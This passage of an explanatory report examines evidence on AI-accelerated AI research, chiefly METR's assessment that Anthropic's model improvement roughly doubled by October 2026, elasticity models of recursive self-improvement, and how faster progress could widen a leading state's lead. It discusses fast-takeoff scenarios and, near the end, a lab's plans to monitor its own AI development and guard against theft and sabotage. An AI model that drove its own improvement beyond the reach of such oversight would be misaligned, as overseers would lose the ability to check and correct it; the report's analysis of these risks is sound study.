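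OpenAI also found that its agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. This difference supports Mazarr's expectation that progress will be uneven. OpenAI says that people remain central to its research.

Measures of activity can exaggerate progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's figures were unaudited and that the company published them days after filing to go public. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems,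 the report relied on a small staff survey and neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far. METR spent eleven weeks studying test scores, data on training and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. In the main calculation, as reported by The Indian Express, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

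METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. "RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

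These findings have important limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team disagreed about some points.

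Employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If the company's progress only doubled, either the employees overestimated the benefit or something other than their own work, such as the time and compute experiments need, limited progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The recursion that MAIM's supporters want to deter had therefore not begun at Anthropic by October.

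Better AI makes research more productive, which in turn makes AI better. Whether a doubling leads to a fast takeoff depends on the strength of this feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models loops like this one with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. The strength of each loop is the product of its elasticities.

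Suppose a single loop has a product of 0.5. Each improvement in AI then leads to another half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on, for a total of twice the original improvement. Progress runs at double speed but does not keep accelerating. A product of 0.9 would make progress ten times as fast, and at 1 or more the acceleration would sustain itself. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though they seemed to be strengthening.

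METR's later finding does not contradict this, because progress can double with a product of only 0.5. But as the product approaches 1, small increases in it have very large effects on progress, so a modest speed-up today is weak evidence that takeoff will be slow. Cunningham and colleagues also allow that AI may improve more at AI research tests than at other valuable tasks. In that case, companies could measure a dramatic acceleration while the leading state's economic and military power grew slowly.

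Some forecasters nevertheless now expect faster progress. Naam's (2026) sceptical assessment, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, appeared in September, before METR reported. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had previously expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027, because automated research would compress so much progress into one year. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes similar revisions by the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano, but warns that some people are overreacting. If officials in Beijing revise their forecasts in the same way, more of them will expect a fast takeoff and find the argument for acting early more persuasive.

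The speedup also affects how large the lead becomes. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and, over the next year, makes as much progress as would have taken two years at the old pace, while its rival continues at that pace. The rival would then need eighteen months to reach the leader's level. If the leader instead made 1.4 years of progress, METR's lower figure, the rival would need about eleven months. China's lag behind American public models has not grown like this, perhaps because Chinese developers are also speeding up. But thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when the data include its unreleased models, so a comparison of public models could miss a growing lead.

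Acceleration may also prompt the leader to start protecting itself before takeoff has properly begun. Anthropic has said it plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely, by the time its AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company may already have reached that point. Better protection against theft would slow rivals that hoped to copy Anthropic's models, and some of the same measures would probably make spying and sabotage harder.
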